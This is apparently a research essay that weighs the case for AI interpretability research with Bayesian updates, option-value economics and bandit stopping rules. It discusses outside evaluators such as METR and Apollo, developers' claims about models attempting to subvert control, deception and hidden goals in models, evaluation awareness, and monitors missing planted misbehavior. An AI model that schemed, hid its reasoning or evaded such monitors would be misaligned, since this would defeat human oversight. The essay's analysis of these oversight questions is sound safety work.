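Companies rarely publish their internal deliberations, so skeptics cannot treat the lack of a public case as proof that no such case exists. They can estimate how much it should change their minds. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that a white-box finding has changed a release decision. Let q be the chance that the public would have heard about it. If there was no such case, silence is certain. The updated chance is then:

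p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. If there is an 80% chance that the company would have published the case, the calculation is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. With only a 30% chance of publication, it is 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. The starting estimate also matters:

| Chance of publication | Starting estimate 25% | Starting estimate 50% | Starting estimate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
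| 30% | 19% | 41% | 68% |

Silence always lowers the estimate, but someone who began fairly confident and thinks companies are secretive can reasonably stay fairly confident.

There are good reasons to expect developers to publish a case in which interpretability changed a decision. A company that markets itself on safety benefits from showing that its research works. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies would copy it. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promises "concrete proof of our progress", and the first of the five goals it assesses is that people solve the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic has also published embarrassing details about its training, including that it repeatedly trained models on transcripts about AI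 deception that it had meant to exclude. Google has reported that its research led to probes in Gemini.

But a company can publish a finding without saying what it did as a result. Anthropic described how an NLA helped to trace Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers to faulty training data, but did not report whether it then fixed the data. If a company would publish 80% of the findings that changed a decision, and mention the decision in only 40% of those cases, outsiders would have a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.4) of hearing about a changed decision. If they initially thought it equally likely that interpretability had or had not changed a decision, hearing of none should lower their estimate that it had to about 40%.

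Concerns about secrecy could make publication even less likely. A full account of why a developer retrained a model might reveal how the developer trains its models. It might also help later models hide the same problem, because published material about AI misbehavior can end up in training data, as the deception transcripts did. These concerns would probably stop a company from publishing details more often than from briefly stating that a white-box finding had delayed a release.

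Developers' silence is stronger evidence against frequent influence than against a single case. If white-box findings had changed five release decisions, and each had an independent 30% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed private would be about 17% (0.7⁵). Starting from even odds between five cases and none, silence would lower the probability of five to about 14%. But the cases might not be independent, because a single confidentiality policy could keep them all private.

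### What reviewers with inside access have reported

Outside reviewers can reduce this uncertainty because they see material that the public doesn't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the nonprofit assessed risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text.

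Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz wrote in summary that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its argument follows from the evidence it describes, but they can't check that evidence, including what the NLAs produced.

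METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish much less of what it saw. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. The assessment was about the speed of AI research, but it shows how much of the evidence behind a judgment about risk can remain private, which supports a lower value for q.

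Outside review has also led to new evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Apollo Research also wants reviewers inside companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers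 that arise while a company is already using the model internally, and that they also suffer from evaluation awareness.

Apollo's standard for this work leaves room for white-box evidence without requiring it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to claim confidently about attempts by a model to subvert the developer's control:

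- training did not reward such attempts;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to make them;
- the model never made one during internal use;
- the developer would detect any reasoning about one.

For the last claim, Apollo asks developers to keep models' written reasoning legible. Reading activations would become more important if that failed.

An embedded evaluator could answer the skeptics' question by asking staff whether any white-box finding had changed a release, and by checking internal records. A yes or no would reveal little about how a company trains its models. METR's terms for its October assessment allowed it to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Suppose an evaluator had a 70% chance of discovering and reporting a real case. If the estimated probability that such a case exists were 41%, and the evaluator looked and reported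 no case, the probability would fall to about 17%.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, would consider a 70% chance of a report too high. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These objections matter less here, because METR would only have to report a fact, not stop a release, and Anthropic would have little reason to suppress an interpretability success. But an understaffed team could miss one. If the chance of a report were only 30%, the same silence would lower the estimate from 41% to about 33%.

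## How long the promise of later results can justify the research

Defenders of interpretability could still argue for the research even if an evaluator with full access found that no release had ever depended on a white-box finding. Developers learn most of what they know about their models by reading what the models write. If that text becomes unreliable, developers will need another way to find out what a model is doing, and they may not have time to build one. A small research program could have one ready in time, so it could be worth its cost before it has affected any decision. Economists call this benefit option value.

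Lindsey argues that less revealing written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. But this kind of appeal to future need can justify almost any research for almost any length of time. Testing it requires estimating how likely the research is to succeed in the time left and what the same people could achieve on other work.

### Option value in economics

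The idea comes from a problem about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that someone could develop now or later. Nobody can reverse the development, and its benefits become clearer with time. A planner who compares only today's average estimates will develop too readily, because leaving the land alone also preserves the chance to choose after learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the extra benefit as a difference:

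option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the eventual payoffs of the two choices, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the value of choosing once the payoffs are known, and it is never less than the second term, which is the value of choosing now.

Suppose a full interpretability program would cost 10 units and has a 30% chance of working, in which case it would bring benefits worth 30. Its expected benefit is 9 units, 1 less than its cost, so a developer should not commit to it today. But suppose a small team could find out for 1 unit whether the approach works. The developer would then run the full program only if it does, for a gain of 20. Without the team's answer, the developer would decline the program and gain nothing, so the option value is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, or 5 after paying for the team.

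Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for firms that can postpone building a factory. Fisher showed that the two formulations are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later distinguished Arrow and Fisher's version, which is the value of learning to someone who has kept the option open (6 in the example), from Dixit and Pindyck's, which is the net value of keeping it open (5).

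The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, gives three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn. Interpretability's future is uncertain, but closing a research team is easier to reverse than flooding a valley, because the papers and code remain and a company can hire researchers again. If the developer in the example closed its team, learned from other people's publications whether the approach worked, and then paid 2 extra units to restart, its average gain would be 0.3 × 18 = 5.4, more than it would gain by keeping the team. The defense therefore depends on how long a restart would take. If written reasoning became useless within months and rebuilding a team took years, the chance to restart would be worth little.

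Fisher also stresses that postponing a decision has value only for someone who learns in the meantime. Google DeepMind's team doubts that current research can teach much about one of the cases defenders should care about most, which is deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. Future models might work this way, leaving no written reasoning to read. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but it is so unsure what they will look like that it finds the problem hard to study productively now. When test problems are this limited, it usually prefers to wait for better ones.

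### A waiting-time model

In interpretability, people learn mostly by trying. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models such situations as a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that produces payoffs at random times if it is good and never if it is bad. Its examples include health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. The players grow more pessimistic the longer they go without a payoff from the risky option, but a single one proves that the option is good.

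The same reasoning gives a simple illustration for interpretability. Let p be the starting chance that an approach works, and r its yearly rate of success if it does. The chance that a working approach would still have produced nothing after t years is exp(−rt). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the approach works after t years without success is:

p · exp(−rt) / [p · exp(−rt) + 1 − p]

Suppose the approach has a 50% chance of working at the start (p = 0.5) and, if it works, produces one success every five years on average (r = 0.2). The chance that it works falls to about 27% after 5 years without success and 12% after 10. The chance of a success in the time left is this figure multiplied by 1 − exp(−r × years left). After 5 years without success, that chance is about 9% with 2 years left (0.27 × 0.33) and 23% with 10 years left (0.27 × 0.86).

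Nobody knows the true values of p and r. With p still at 0.5 and five years already gone, the results change with r as follows:

| Yearly success rate, if the approach works | Chance it works after 5 years without success | Chance of success in the next 2 years | Chance of success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 7% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 5% | 8% |
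| 1 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

A slow approach could easily have produced nothing in five years, but it is also unlikely to produce anything in the next two. A fast approach would probably have succeeded by now. So no value of r gives more than about a 9% chance of success within two years, or about 21% for someone who began 80% confident. A defender who thinks little time is left therefore cannot defend the argument just by saying that the research is slow.

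### When the clock started

The result also depends on when the clock started. With p at 0.5 and r at 0.2, four possible starting dates give these figures at the end of 2026:

| Start of the clock | Years without success | Chance the approach works | Chance of success in the next 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, feature visualization | 11 | 10% | 3% |
| 2021, the plan to reverse-engineer language models | 5 | 27% | 9% |
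| 2023, sparse autoencoders on language models | 3 | 35% | 12% |
| May 2026, natural language autoencoders | 0.6 | 47% | 16% |

Hendrycks and Hiscott write of more than a decade of effort, counting from around the earliest starting date. People who work on newer tools can reply that those tools have had little time to produce results. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, dates from 2026, and researchers had already improved on it by October.

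However, if the waiting period starts over with every new tool, the research can never be judged a failure. A method that follows several disappointments should also start with a lower estimated chance of success than its predecessors had. Laplace's rule of succession puts that chance at 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. If feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders count as three failures, the next method starts at 20%, and its chance of success within two years is about 6% instead of 16%. This is harsh when a tool's designers learned from earlier mistakes, and sparse autoencoders did not fail at everything, but some penalty of this kind is reasonable.

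How long it is reasonable to wait for results also depends on what counts as a success. Google's probes are already a success for white-box methods in general, so the waiting-time model applies to the reverse-engineering and release claims but not to the white-box claim.

Some researchers think reverse-engineering has been judged by the wrong method. If Cammarata is right that neurons were legible all along, the years spent on sparse autoencoders are weak evidence about what studying neurons directly can achieve. Others doubt that much has changed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanisms.

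Hilton's figure gives a rough idea of how far there is to go, if people can measure the share of a model they understand. Going from 0.01% to 90% takes about 13 doublings. That would take 13 years if understanding doubled every year, and reaching 90% within two years would require doubling about every eight weeks.

The more traditional route is also at an early stage. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that some connections between a network's interpretable parts are irrelevant or even harmful to its behavior, and a reader would have to tell them apart from the ones that matter. In August 2026, the researchers were studying this problem in a one-layer transformer.

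### How much time is left

In 2025, Amodei estimated that a dependable scan was five to ten years away, which means between 2030 and 2035. Many forecasters now expect much stronger AI well before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

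Their main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's AI progress has been running at about twice its historical rate. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. It also reports that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that the public version omits the evidence that growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

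These forecasts have moved a great deal in a single year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. At that pace, the rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.
- Within a few months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
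- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report three months later.

This is a good reason not to build a research plan around one date, but recent forecasting errors do not suggest that there is extra time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the general public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

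The waiting-time model can allow for an uncertain deadline. Suppose a result must arrive within some period to be useful, with a 50% chance that the period is one year, a 30% chance that it is three, and a 20% chance that it is ten. With a success rate of 0.2 a year and five years already spent without a success, the chance of succeeding in time is about 11%. More than two fifths of that comes from the ten-year period, the least likely case. Long projects therefore get much of their value from the possibility that AI develops slowly. Google DeepMind's team, however, gives extra weight to the next two to five years.

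The forecasts also assume that developers won't deliberately slow down, though they still could. In the model, extending a two-year window to four years would raise the chance of success from about 9% to 15%. Researchers who most want more time for interpretability therefore have a strong stake in proposals to slow AI development, whether or not their own tools improve.

### Research done by AI agents

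Stronger AI would also speed up interpretability research. Google DeepMind's team reports that agents already carry out some investigations for its researchers, and Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of neurons. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let experts in other fields ask why a model behaves as it does, get an explanation in their own terms, and request a correction. The proposal is a research agenda with eight open questions, and Barez concedes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

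If agents made the research five times as fast, two years would cover what now takes ten, and the chance of success in the example would rise from 9% to 23%. However fast the work became, the chance could not exceed 27%, because that is the chance that the approach works at all.

Defenders have a better argument if earlier attempts failed for lack of labor. Explaining a single answer from a model used to take a person hours, so a workable approach might have been too slow for people to complete. Suppose that an approach that works would succeed at a rate of 0.05 a year with human researchers and 0.5 a year with agents. Five years without success would then leave a 44% chance that the approach works, and the chance of success in the next two years would be about 28% with agents, compared with 4% without them. Of all the variations considered here that start from even odds, this one most favors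 continuing with a two-year deadline.

The argument that AI agents will help interpretability succeed in time assumes that they will speed it up much more than the rest of AI research. If both became twice as fast, the deadline would arrive in half the time and the chance of success would not change. The tests behind METR's estimate mostly have clear goals and answers that researchers can check. Agents may well improve quickly at tasks of this kind, such as predicting when a neuron will fire. Judgments about whether a model has a hidden motive are harder to check because confirmed cases are so rare.

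Another difficulty is that defenders want interpretability for a time when a developer can't trust what its models write, and an agent's report on another model's activations is also written by a model. The developer could use an older model that it trusts more, or have agents produce evidence that people and simple programs can check, such as a prediction of what happens when someone removes a feature. These checks must exist before the developer needs them, so human researchers can usefully work on them now, even if agents later do most of the research.

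### What else the researchers could do

Keeping a program alive uses people who could do something else. Keller and colleagues' model gives a rule for when to switch. Let s be the yearly value of the alternative work, g the average yearly value of the risky approach if it works, and d the discount rate, which measures how much less a later benefit counts. With r as the success rate, a single decision-maker should stop when the chance that the approach works falls below:

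(d/r) · s / [(1 + d/r)(g − s) + (d/r) · s]

If the approach would be worth five times as much as the alternative (s = 1, g = 5), with d at 0.1 and r at 0.2, this threshold is about 8%. Someone who considered only the immediate return would stop at 20%. Starting from even odds, the chance that the approach works falls to 20% after about 7 years without success and to 8% after about 12. The option value accounts for the extra five years, during which the researchers accept a poor expected return because they may learn that the approach works.

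A deadline acts like a higher discount rate. Raising d to 0.5, which roughly fits a window expected to last two years, moves the threshold to 15% and the stopping time to between 8 and 9 years. A program that started in 2021, with a 27% chance of working, would still pass. But if the approach would be worth only twice as much as the alternative, the threshold would be 42%, and the program should have stopped in its second year. So the decision depends heavily on how much better than existing methods a working tool would be. That advantage would change if written reasoning became unreliable, so evidence about written reasoning bears on the defense more directly than another small improvement in a white-box tool.

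In this model, companies may also invest too little, because each can see the others' results and so has a reason to let them run the experiments. In Keller and colleagues' symmetric equilibrium, a group gives up at the same point as a single player would, although its members would do better together by continuing longer. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) extended the model to players whose alternatives to experimenting differ in value. When the difference is large enough, the player with the better alternative experiments less, which may explain why so many innovations come from startups rather than market leaders.

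A large company can let a startup take the early risk and pay for access once the results look promising, and this fits interpretability to some extent. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have other urgent safety work for their researchers, and both moved away from full reverse-engineering, while Goodfire, a startup, has taken up the study of neurons. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

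Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, thinks the field already has more than enough curiosity-driven work. That can be true even if such work is worth continuing for its possible later results, because the first few researchers on a neglected approach usually each add more than the hundredth. This option value is an argument for a small program, but not for a program of any size.

### Precedents from slow science

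Defenders often point to basic science that took a long time to produce useful results, as Ngo did with Newton and Darwin. Neural networks are a closer example, since they were a minority interest for decades before they came to dominate AI. These examples show that a long wait for results does not prove an approach wrong, which the waiting-time model already allows.

Examples of research that succeeded after years of failure are weak evidence of how often such research succeeds, because people remember successes more readily than failures. If 10 of every 100 research programs with a long record of failure eventually succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, they will remember 9 successes and 4 or 5 failures. Someone judging from memory would conclude that about two thirds of these programs succeed, when only a tenth do.

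A fair comparison would also include research programs that had to deliver by a deadline. Newton's mechanics would have been just as true and nearly as useful if it had come 50 years later. A method for finding hidden goals is worth much less if it arrives after developers have given important work to models with such goals. Neural networks are a poor precedent for interpretability because their advocates could wait for faster computers.

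### Stopping rules both sides could accept

Advocates and skeptics are unlikely to agree on a stopping date, because they start with different beliefs. At a success rate of 0.2, someone who began 80% confident would need about 18 years without success to fall to 10%, and someone who began at 20% would need only 4. They could more easily agree on a test in advance. For that, they need to agree only on how often an approach that works would pass, and how often one that doesn't would pass by luck. If those chances are 80% and 10%, the result moves both sides:

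| Starting confidence | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 47% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |

A second independent failure would lower the advocate's estimate to about 16%. The two sides might still disagree about the research, but the advocate would find a large program much harder to defend.

Anthropic has already written a research goal that could serve as a pattern. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 with a target of January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks against its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such attacks. Anthropic stated moderate confidence of success and marked the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April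 and September. The company's pledge to incorporate interpretability "meaningfully" has no date, no method to be compared against and no stated level of confidence.

An equivalent goal for interpretability could require auditors with white-box tools to find planted flaws that equally skilled auditors miss when they have only transcripts, prompts and the training data. Skeptics would probably insist that the second group have the training data, since searching it worked so well in the auditing games. Advocates would want the test to use models whose flaws leave few traces in their outputs, because those are the cases where they want to keep the option of using interpretability. Each side should be able to accept the other's condition.

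The time limit has to suit the method. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration works for a small experiment but not for a whole program. If a working approach succeeds an average of 0.2 times a year, a rule that ends programs after 18 months without success would abandon it 74% of the time. At an average of one success a year, the rule would abandon it 22% of the time. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months therefore makes sense for applied tools that should show results quickly, but failing to explain a whole network in that time would be very weak evidence against the approach.

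AI agents complicate any limit set in calendar years, because a team with thousands of them could do many years of work in one. A limit on total effort, including the agents' compute, would be harder to get around. A new method could have its own allowance within that total, so that researchers can't get a larger total by renaming the project.

A developer that stops the research could also keep a few people to maintain the tools and adapt them to each new model, and decide in advance what would make it expand the team again. A natural trigger is a measured drop in how much a model's written reasoning reveals, for example when monitors that read it begin to miss a set share of planted misbehavior. The developer would have to set that share low enough to leave time for the research before the monitoring fails.
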